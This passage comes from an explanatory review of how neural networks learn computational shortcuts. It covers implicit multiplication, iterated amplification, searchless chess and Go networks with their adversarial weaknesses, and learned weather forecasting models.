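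Other networks solve the same task differently. According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead to a different circuit, and simple networks without attention use far more speeds than transformers do. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the rotation features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some features over others.

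### When training misses a shortcut that fits

Ordinary training sometimes fails to find a shortcut that a network has the capacity for. The standard example is long multiplication. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) got around the problem by gradually removing the written working from the training examples. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers and 117 million weights, to write out the partial products before the answer. They then deleted the first eight tokens of the working, continued training, and repeated this until only the question and the answer remained.

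| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Accuracy with the working written out | Accuracy after ordinary training without working | Accuracy after gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

For nine-digit numbers, the model skips 246 written tokens and the forward passes that would produce them, and it answers 11 times faster. The reduction in total work is harder to determine, because long multiplication of two nine-digit numbers involves 81 products of single digits, and the model has to do something equivalent while it reads the question and writes the answer. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can more easily learn to do the early part of the working without writing it out, because it can spread that part over all the positions of the question. Accuracy was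 much lower when they deleted the working from the end instead of the start.

The method is also fragile. Training failed when the researchers deleted 16 tokens at a time instead of eight. Two runs differed only in their random seed, but just one learned nine-digit multiplication. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could no longer do all of the working internally. When it wrote out part of the working, it still reached more than 70 per cent accuracy and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out all of it. Other researchers have since tried more ways to keep the steps inside the network. *SIM-CoT* (2025), which adds training signals for each hidden step, lists more than a dozen such methods.

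*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) then examined why ordinary training fails. A two-layer transformer learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 100 per cent accuracy when the intermediate steps were gradually removed during training, but reached less than 1 per cent with ordinary training. A 12-layer network did no better with ordinary training, so a lack of layers was not the cause.

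The middle digits of the product are the hardest to compute. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the last digit needs only 1 × 5, while the thousands digit needs four products, 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5. These add up to 48, and the 1 carried over from the hundreds makes 49, so the digit is 9 and 4 carries over. With ordinary training, the network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but almost no complete answers.

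The network that had learned by gradual removal handled these digits in two stages. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the text. Its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues then trained a new two-layer network on questions and answers alone, but also required it to predict the running sum, such as the 49 above, at each digit of the answer. This network reached 99 per cent. Two layers were therefore enough for the shortcut, but ordinary training had settled on a partial solution that small changes to the weights did not turn into the full one.

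*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line, which puts digits that must be combined far apart. On a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only steps between neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers can carry them out. But that network repeats local steps, so it is closer to the reference procedure than to a shortcut. The two papers are compatible if the question is what a transformer can learn to do in one pass.

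### Learning from answers that the network helped to produce

The training methods described so far need correct answers, and gradual removal also needs the complete working. Both normally come from running the reference procedure, which is impossible once T is very large. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, which needs neither. An expert who can't answer a question directly splits it into easier ones. The network answers those, and the expert combines the results. The network then trains to give the combined answer directly. After that it can help with slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

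One of their tasks uses a fixed rearrangement σ of 64 items and asks where item x ends up after σ has acted 63 times. The reference procedure looks up 63 moves one after another. The expert uses the rule

σ⁶³(x) = σ(σ³¹(σ³¹(x)))

and asks the network two questions about 31 moves, then looks up the last move. The network learned to answer those questions in the same way, from questions about 15 moves. If every level works, a direct answer from the network stands in for a whole tree of small questions, and the tree can grow exponentially with the number of levels. Nobody ever has to write out the tree, because each training example contains only one split.

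The network learned this task and four others, including finding the shortest path through a graph with 64 points. It needed only modestly more training steps than a network that received the correct answers. For each task, the expert had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 splits, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of depth, because an answer about 63 moves is right only if several answers about shorter sequences are right too.

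Christiano and colleagues discarded the tree after training. They expected that the network would generally not follow the expert's method and that "it may learn heuristics that treat the problem holistically". They considered this important because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. Because the trained network need not follow the expert's method, the expert's splits do not explain how it gets its answer.

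This work is now mainly of historical interest. The networks were tiny, and a short program replaced the human expert. But later plans for supervising AI systems used the same idea. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes several that build on amplification, including one in which a person who can consult the model also inspects it at intervals during training. Debate, which Christiano and Amodei proposed with Geoffrey Irving earlier in 2018, also breaks a question into parts, but each part is handled by a system defending a particular answer.

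### Longer problems, same network

Liu and colleagues' transformers made errors on rare counts and became much less accurate on sequences longer than any in training. One possible cause was that the networks had not been trained on the later positions. Shifting the training sequences to random positions covered those and helped, but it did not restore full accuracy.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down the automaton's state after every input and to give more weight to recent text. This solved both problems, and the models stayed perfectly accurate on rare counts and on longer sequences, as LSTMs did. But it removed the saving in serial depth, since a model that writes T states must again take T consecutive steps.

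The models that tracked shuffles also failed beyond a certain sequence length. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy dropped below 98 per cent, which was usually close to the training length. Models that only merged shuffles generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models that also counted swaps. In the models that counted swaps, the odd-or-even result stayed correct on longer sequences than the full order did, so the errors came from the other part of the calculation. Different runs represented that part differently, and Li and colleagues suspect that it relies on rules of thumb or memorised cases. It may also be hard to learn because, with three cups, a network can't combine two rotations correctly without taking account of the swaps between them.

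Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a task in which T varies from one input to the next. In the Collatz sequence, an odd number n is followed by (3n + 1)/2 and an even number by n/2. Their networks receive an odd number and must skip ahead to the final result of the reference procedure, which applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. Starting from 7, the procedure takes three steps up, to 11, 17 and 26, and one step down, to 13, so T is 4.

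If k is the number of steps up and k′ the number of steps down, a single formula gives the result:

((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

For 7, this is (27/8 × 8 − 1)/2 = 13. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of the input determine both k and k′. So a shortcut exists for every input, but it must use more digits as T grows.

The researchers trained 56 small transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with inputs up to 10¹². Networks that read and wrote numbers in base 16, 24 or 32 reached 99.7 per cent accuracy, while the network for base 3 reached only 25 per cent. Bases 16, 24 and 32 are divisible by high powers of 2, so the last few digits of a number directly give its last binary digits.

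Despite these differences, the networks all learned in the same order. They first solved the inputs with one step up and one step down, which make up a quarter of all odd numbers. They then learned other combinations of k and k′ in increasing order of k + k′. Accuracy jumped from 25 to 37 to 55 per cent, and so on. A network solved more than 95 per cent of the inputs with combinations it had learned and less than 1 per cent of the others.

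The wrong answers also followed a pattern. In the odd bases, about 70 per cent of them were exactly the correct value multiplied by a small power of 2, such as 2, 4 or 8. The base-27 network, for example, could do up to three halvings after a single step up, and it stopped after three when an input needed more. Applied to 21, the same rule would go up to 32 and halve three times to give 4, whereas the correct procedure halves five times to reach 1. The network did the arithmetic correctly but repeated it too few times. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the hard part for these networks is working out how long a loop should run.

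An overall accuracy figure can hide this pattern. The base-24 network was right on 99.7 per cent of test inputs, but on only 43 per cent of those with ten steps up and none of those with eleven or more. Only about one odd number in a thousand has eleven or more steps up, so these failures hardly affect the average. The network's wrong answers also looked plausible, since more than nine in ten were within 3 per cent of the correct value.

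As a remedy, Charton and Narayanan trained networks on more of the rare long cases by choosing k evenly between 1 and 16. The base-24 network improved from 99.7 to 100 per cent on the usual test, to the nearest tenth. Most of the other networks with even bases got worse, and those with odd bases learned almost nothing. The networks with odd bases seem to need the easy cases that dominate ordinary random samples to start learning.

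This account of the errors leaves part of the method unexplained. The odd-base networks sort their inputs by binary endings, which they can't read directly from the digits. When Charton and Narayanan trained similar networks only to convert numbers from one base to another, nearly all of them failed. The researchers call it a mystery how the odd-base networks get this information.

### What carries over to large models

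Some of these results apply to networks of any size, including large models, because they are counterexamples to general rules. Failed training doesn't prove that a network is too small for a task, as the two-layer multiplier shows. A network with high average accuracy can still fail completely on the longest cases. Two models with the same design and equally good test results may use different methods, so findings from inspecting one may not apply to the other.

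It is less certain that large models use the particular methods found in these experiments. Li and colleagues leave open whether a model that merges shuffles also merges events when it reads a story. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer doing one task, and they note that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

Deng and colleagues also tried gradual removal on larger models, using school-level word problems instead of multiplication. Mistral 7B, with 7 billion weights, solved 38 per cent of them after ordinary training without working, 51 per cent after gradual removal and 68 per cent with the working written out. For Phi-3, with 3.8 billion weights, the figures were 28, 31 and 74 per cent. The working for these problems was only about 20 tokens long, compared with 246 for nine-digit multiplication, yet both models were less accurate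 after gradual removal than with the working written out. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how much working a model can learn to do without writing it out. Long multiplication follows the same pattern every time, while each word problem needs its own sequence of steps.

The savings in these experiments are also small compared with the gaps that worry researchers who study debate. The reference procedures take at most a few hundred steps, so a computer can produce millions of correct answers for training and mark every answer in the tests. Neither would be practical with a procedure of 10¹² steps. Amplification might supply training answers for such a procedure, but Christiano and colleagues tested it only on tasks whose correct answers they could compute and that a program could split into subtasks. They say their experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break real problems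 down in the same way.

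## Chess and Go networks that replace search

The reference procedure for chess is to search every line of play to the end, which no computer could ever finish. Networks have learned to play well without doing any of this search, so the gap between the procedure and what the network computes is far larger than in multiplication or cup shuffling. Game results show how good a network's moves are overall, even when nobody can check them one by one.

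### Search as a reference procedure

The procedure these networks replace is *game-tree search*. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies leave White 3 or 5 pawns ahead. After B, they leave White 2 or 9 pawns ahead. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and White should play A. This rule, called minimax, works for a tree of any depth. It starts at the final positions in the tree and works back, taking the highest value where White is to move and the lowest where Black is, and a person could check each comparison.

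A chess search covers too many positions for a person to check. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) leads to about 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. A person checking one per second would need 23 years. Searching to the end of the game is impossible even for computers, so chess programs stop early and estimate the value of the positions they have reached. In Stockfish, a small neural network makes this estimate, so even its search contains steps that people can't check.

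Chess programs also skip most of the tree. In the example, once one reply to B holds White to 2, the program can skip the other reply, because A already guarantees 3. This trick, *alpha-beta pruning*, works best when the program tries good moves first. If it always tries the best move first, it needs only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions to get the same answer. Those 54,000 positions are a kind of certificate, because a checker can confirm the value without visiting the rest. But the certificate becomes 30 times as long with every two extra moves of depth.

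Other programs let a network guide the search. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which adds one position to the tree at a time. Each of these steps is called a visit. The network's policy output picks out promising moves, its value output estimates who is winning, and the search gives more visits to moves that turn out well. The program then plays the move with the most visits.

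### A network trained on a search program's verdicts

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to play chess without searching a tree of moves. The networks learned from Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each move, expressed as a percentage. The largest network has 16 layers.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the network with its teacher and with Leela in a tournament, in games against other programs on the chess site Lichess, and on 10,000 puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds every move of the solution.

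| Program | Tree search | Tournament rating | Lichess rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | no | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy output only | no | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | no | 2418 | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 steps of search per move | yes | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

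The network can't have got these results by memorisation, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in its training data. But its Elo rating is 412 points below that of Stockfish, the engine whose evaluations it was trained on, so it would score about 9 per cent against Stockfish. More accurate evaluations would probably not have closed the gap, because giving Stockfish ten times as long for each one made no clear difference in a trial with a smaller network.

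The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, after the highest title in chess. They offer three reasons why the rating is almost 600 points higher than against programs. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on. People and programs also rarely play each other on the site, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs were each due to a single blunder.

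Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that the evidence does not support calling these networks "grandmaster" level. They note that nobody has tested the networks in long games, and that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the label for a newer Leela network, and the only games against people it cites as evidence are a 5–0 result against one player rated a little over 2100.

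The program also used search in some positions. Many moves win in an overwhelming position, and the network gives them nearly the same score, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. When the network's top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. This affected only games that were already won, but the network alone sometimes failed to finish those games.

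Performance also fell on unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order and the other rules barely change. The smallest of the three main networks, with 9 million weights, had its rating drop from 2054 to 1539 when it played this version against programs. A search program applies the same rules from any starting position, although its estimates of the positions where the search stops may get worse.

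### Three ways to count the saving

Whether the transformer takes a shortcut depends on the unit used to measure computation. The figures here are rough estimates, not results from Ruoss and colleagues' paper. They assume that Stockfish examines about a million positions a second on one processor core, a typical speed, and that a position has 30 legal moves.

| Unit | Transformer, per move played | Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move |
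|---|---|---|
| Positions examined | 1, paired with each of 30 moves | about 1.5 million |
| Serial depth | about 2,000 steps | billions of steps, as the program normally runs |
| Total work | about 1.3 × 10¹² operations | perhaps 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ operations |

The network needs only 30 forward passes, while plain minimax evaluates 729 million positions. The passes don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time, which takes far fewer serial steps than searching positions one by one. But plain minimax can also run in few serial steps. A big enough machine could evaluate all the positions at once and then find each highest or lowest value by comparing moves in pairs, which takes five rounds for each of the six levels. Alpha-beta pruning evaluates fewer positions but loses this parallelism, because the program has to finish one branch before it knows which others it can skip.

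The transformer probably does no less total computation than Stockfish. Each of its 270 million weights is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each of the 79 tokens that describe the position and the move. Evaluating 30 moves therefore takes 2 × 270 million × 79 × 30, or about 1.3 × 10¹² operations. A processor core does perhaps a tenth of that, or less, in a second and a half. The network still answers much sooner, in 57 milliseconds on average against Stockfish's 1,525, because it runs on a chip that does many multiplications at once.

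This network therefore meets the definition of a learned shortcut in the number of positions it examines and in serial depth, but not in total work. Its design is part of the reason it doesn't reduce total work. Leela's policy output, by contrast, scores every legal move in a single pass. For a Leela network with 109 million weights and one token for each of the 64 squares, the same formula gives 2 × 109 million × 64, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per move. That is roughly a ninetieth of the transformer's total, for play of similar strength. It is also in the same range as Stockfish's total, though Stockfish plays much better.

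A later paper, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), describes a transformer whose attention adapts to the geometry of the board, so that it can link squares a rook's or a knight's move apart. This design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating, and Leela then beat Stockfish to win major computer tournaments, with its search switched on. The strongest chess programs still search, and they use networks to improve that search.

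### Trading search for training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. For boards up to 9 × 9, a program that plays perfectly exists, so Jones could measure the networks against perfect play as well as against one another.

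The training method was AlphaZero's. A network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network learns to predict those moves. The improved network then guides the next round of searches. This resembles iterated amplification, with the search replacing the expert who combines the network's answers. The method trains the results of many searches into the network's weights without using human games or an outside program's evaluations.

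Jones trained about 200 networks, varying their training and the amount of search they used in play. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program could use about 15 times less computation per move and play equally well. With a hundred times the training computation, it would need only 1/225 as much computation per move. This tradeoff ends when the search has shrunk to a single position.

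Even at this favorable rate, extra training saves computation overall only if the network plays a great many moves, because training uses far more computation than a single move. If the original training used as much computation as a billion moves, ten times as much training would yield a net saving only after about 9.6 billion moves. Jones had expected computation during play to be far more effective than training, since it can concentrate on the position on the board, whereas training has to improve play on all the positions that might come up.

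In these experiments, adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, the training would grow by a factor of about 280 million. In practice, programs for large games therefore play imperfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, also improves predictably with training computation.

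### Looking for search inside the network

A strong searchless network might carry out a compressed search inside its layers, following possible moves and replies without outputting them. Or it might recognise patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once, and judge moves by how similar ones have turned out. A compressed search would contain a line of play that a person could try out, but a large collection of patterns might contain no argument to check.

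The Leela network with 109 million weights can't be running a full search internally, because a layer holds only 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations, too few to store a million positions separately. If the network does run a compressed search, it could realistically follow only a few well-chosen lines of play.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) searched for such lines in that network. The researchers needed positions that surface patterns would not solve, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers asked whether the network uses information about the third move, the rook's, when it chooses the first.

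Jenner and colleagues' main test was activation patching, which Li, Guo and Andreas also used on models tracking shuffles. They made a small change to each position that altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the internal values for one square from the changed position into the run on the original. In layer 10, copying the values for the third move's destination reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a fall in its probability from 50 to 13 per cent would. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

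Jenner and colleagues next tested the effect of removing connections. One attention head often carried information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting that single attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the probability of the right move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other attention heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Blocking the heads that could compute the consequences of the third move had an effect at least that large in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested.

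A probe trained to predict the third move's destination from the network's internal values was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together, the tests are good evidence that the network looks ahead, because it contains information about a later move and depends on that information when choosing the first move. They do not show how the network finds the later move, or how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead, which follows one line of moves, from search, which compares several, and they tested only for look-ahead.

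*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether a chess network considers more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disturbing the network's internal values at the destination square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, which is closer to search than following a single line.

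Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh it did only somewhat better than on a random network. The same attention head that carried information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth.

Other results fit better with the view that the network matches patterns. The parts of the network that mattered depended strongly on the kind of position, such as whether the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. One attention head was more important when the line ended in checkmate, and another when it did not. A general search method would treat all these lines alike. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way.

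Ruoss and colleagues had suggested that a deeper network might carry out more search steps in sequence. When they varied the depth and kept the number of weights the same, a network with 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent of the puzzles, while networks with 8 and 32 layers each solved 79.5 per cent. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that every extra layer lets the network look further ahead. It is weaker evidence about look-ahead in general, since a network may not learn to use the depth it has.

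### Right answers that the last layers discard

A network may not play a line of look-ahead that is found inside it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network and read off the move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its tournament rating with these moves rose from 351 at the input to about 1000 in the middle of the network, stayed almost level for several layers, then jumped from 1117 to 2268 over the last three.

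For some puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer, but later layers replaced it with another move before the output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that met the same conditions and that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network favours the rest of the winning moves once the first has been played. In 45.6 per cent of them, the winning line ends in checkmate.

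The look-ahead was working in these positions. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave much the same results as on solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. The network's value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose in 97 per cent of cases.

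The winning line gives up material in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network rejects the winning move and plays a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats. This preference is sensible in most games, because giving up a piece usually loses.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this preference for safety was the cause by changing the network's internal values just before the last layer, in the direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated the direction from positions in ordinary games, not from the puzzles. The changed network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The preference therefore explains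 a large part of the failures, though they did the causal tests on only one network and can't yet say exactly how its weights produce the preference.

They also checked whether the training goal was to blame, since Leela's policy output is trained to predict the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the right move, so training would have favoured that move if these positions had come up. The network had learned a habit that worked on its training positions and applied it to puzzles where it was wrong. Given enough search, the full program found the winning moves again, but it needed more search than it would have with suggestions from the second-to-last layer.

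Training such habits away can make a network play worse. Miłosz and colleagues trained a newer and stronger Leela network further. Of the versions in their study, the one trained only on puzzles improved the most on puzzles, but it lost about 260 rating points in play. Training the network on games against itself, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network rated highly, raised its puzzle score from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent without making its play worse. The additional puzzles it solved were near misses, and none were puzzles in which the original network had given the winning move less than about a 5 per cent chance.

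Each side of the dispute is right about part of the computation. The network follows short lines of play in sharp positions, and interfering with this look-ahead changes the move it chooses. But its learned preferences also affect the choice and can lead it to reject a winning line. An auditor who found the look-ahead and confirmed that it was correct would still not know which move the network would play.

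The positions in these studies are among the easiest to check without examining the network. To confirm a mate in two, a person needs the first move and a mating answer to each legal reply, which is at most a few dozen short lines. The researchers also trained the probes on puzzles whose solutions they already had. Most chess moves win nothing by force, and the reason for playing one may be a slight advantage many moves later. No short line can confirm such a move, and the experiments provide little evidence of how the network chooses it. Researchers have taught grandmasters some concepts taken from AlphaZero, but learning a network's concepts is not the same as checking a particular move.

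### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A Go network's moves can be tested in games, but even a long record of wins can leave major weaknesses undetected, so it does not make up for the missing justification. In Go, players place stones on a board and capture an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is trained much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any person.

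Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs, called adversaries, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their best adversary took 14 per cent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It won every one of 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It kept winning when KataGo searched:

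| KataGo's search, visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| 4,096 (already far beyond the best people) | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million (over an hour per move on a good home computer) | 72% |

Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it defeats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of such a game, KataGo's value output typically puts its own chance of winning above 99 per cent. This estimate often does not fall until one move before the capture. An expert Go player on the team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

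More search helped, but much less than an independent check should have, probably because the search relies on KataGo's network. The network determines which moves get visits and estimates the value of the positions at the ends of the tree. If its estimates are wrong about the ring in all of those positions, ten million visits mostly repeat the mistake. A plain search would find the capture if it continued until the group came off the board, but the computation required grows exponentially with depth.

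Nobody seems to have exploited the weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. Their games tested it only on positions that people normally reach. Good performance on usual inputs again did not rule out failure on the worst ones, and here an opponent can produce the worst ones on purpose.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this type. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same trick to win 47 per cent of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits per move.

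Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More training on the bad positions.** Networks from late 2023 and May 2024 had had more than twice as much of this training as the one Wang and colleagues tested. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the 2024 network at 65,536 visits per move. Another adversary beat the 2023 network with a different trick, which did not need a ring.
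- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against KataGo. The final version could beat all the earlier adversaries. A fresh one won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, after less than 5 per cent of its training computation.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network examines small neighbourhoods of the board and combines them, which might make it hard to follow a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to professional level instead, and the ring trick beat that too.

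The third result suggests the fault lies more in the training than in the network's design. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays equal opponents may never reach the positions that would expose the mistake. The networks didn't learn the general rule from their training examples. Each defence worked against the attacks used in training but failed against variations that look almost the same to a person.

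People can see what is going wrong in these games because they can tell, without KataGo's evaluation, when a group of stones is about to be captured. A novice can learn to defend against the trick after a short explanation. KataGo evaluates nearly every other position better than people do, and in those positions they have no comparable way to notice an error.

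## Weather and protein models that replace simulation

Weather services complete simulations of the atmosphere several times a day, whereas no one can finish the search that a Go network replaces. Learned models now produce the same kinds of forecasts without running a simulation, and anyone can compare both sets of forecasts with the actual weather within days. Protein models also skip a simulation, but their answers are harder to test.

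### Simulating the atmosphere and skipping ahead

A numerical weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) makes this estimate by combining an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and ground stations. The estimate gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in every cell of a global grid. A computer then uses the laws of physics to calculate how fast each value is changing, updates all the values to a short time later, and repeats the calculation.

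Suppose the cells are 9 km apart, the wind blows at 10 metres per second and the next cell upwind is 2 degrees warmer. In ten minutes the wind carries the air 6 km, two-thirds of the way between the cells, so the temperature rises by about 1.3 degrees. A person could check that step. But in six hours the same wind carries air across 24 cells, and the neighbouring cell's temperature is no longer useful for estimating the change. The interval therefore has to be short, and at ten minutes a 15-day forecast would take 2,160 rounds, each covering the whole grid.

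GenCast, a model from Google DeepMind, covers the same 15 days in 30 steps of 12 hours. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GenCast*, 2023) trained it on 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model. They did not give the network the equations of motion. It takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere and produces the next one, which becomes part of the input for the following step.

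Small errors in the starting state grow, so forecasters usually run an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that differ slightly. If 10 of the 50 have a storm reaching a city, the forecast probability is 20 per cent. GenCast varies its forecasts by starting each step from random noise, which the network refines into one possible state of the atmosphere. Most earlier learned models were *deterministic*, meaning they gave a single forecast. They were usually trained to minimise squared error, which pushes a network towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm might be in either of two places, that average shows a weak storm in each.

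### What the learned models save

ECMWF's own learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which has run beside its physics model since February 2025. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, has made live forecasts since June 2025. These are the reported running times for a single forecast on one specialised chip:

| Model | Hours per step | Forecast length | Steps | Running time |
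|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 12 | 15 days | 30 | about 8 minutes |
| AIFS, 2024 version | 6 | 10 days | 40 | about 2.5 minutes |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 6 | 15 days | 60 | under a minute |

By comparison, physics models need on the order of 1,000 ordinary processors, according to *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). The saving in serial depth is harder to determine. The learned models take far fewer steps, but each step requires at least one pass through a deep network, and GenCast needs several.

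Energy use is a rough measure of total computation. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble version of AIFS runs over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. But AIFS uses a 31 km grid and the physics ensemble a 9 km grid. The finer grid has about 12 times as many columns of air, and if its time steps are proportionally shorter, the resolution difference alone accounts for about 40 times as much computation. The chips that run neural networks also do more arithmetic per unit of energy than ordinary processors. The reduction in elementary operations at equal resolution must therefore be much smaller than a thousandfold.

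For a forecaster, though, it is fairer to compare models at equal accuracy than at equal resolution, and the learned models are accurate despite their coarse grids. GenCast's forecasts were better than those of ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and time ahead. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones misplaced the centre of a storm by 230 km on average five days ahead, compared with 370 km for the physics ensemble. The model also predicted wind speeds more accurately than a specialised American hurricane model with a much finer grid, although forecasters had assumed that this required fine detail around the storm's core. How it predicts wind speeds so accurately on a 28 km grid is an open research question, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

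Training takes little energy by comparison. AIFS trained for about a week on 64 chips, long enough to make some 258,000 forecasts. If energy use is proportional to running time, training used as much energy as about 260 physics forecasts, or two months of forecasts at four a day. This estimate leaves out the energy used to produce ERA5, for which ECMWF ran a physics model through decades of past weather. AIFS replaces the simulation of future weather, but it still takes its starting state from the physics-based system.

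### Record heat and unprecedented storms

A simulation applies the same equations in record-breaking weather as in any other, but a network might depend on having seen similar weather in training. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on local records for heat, cold and wind. They counted a later value as a record if it went beyond the most extreme value for that place and month from 1979 to 2017. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

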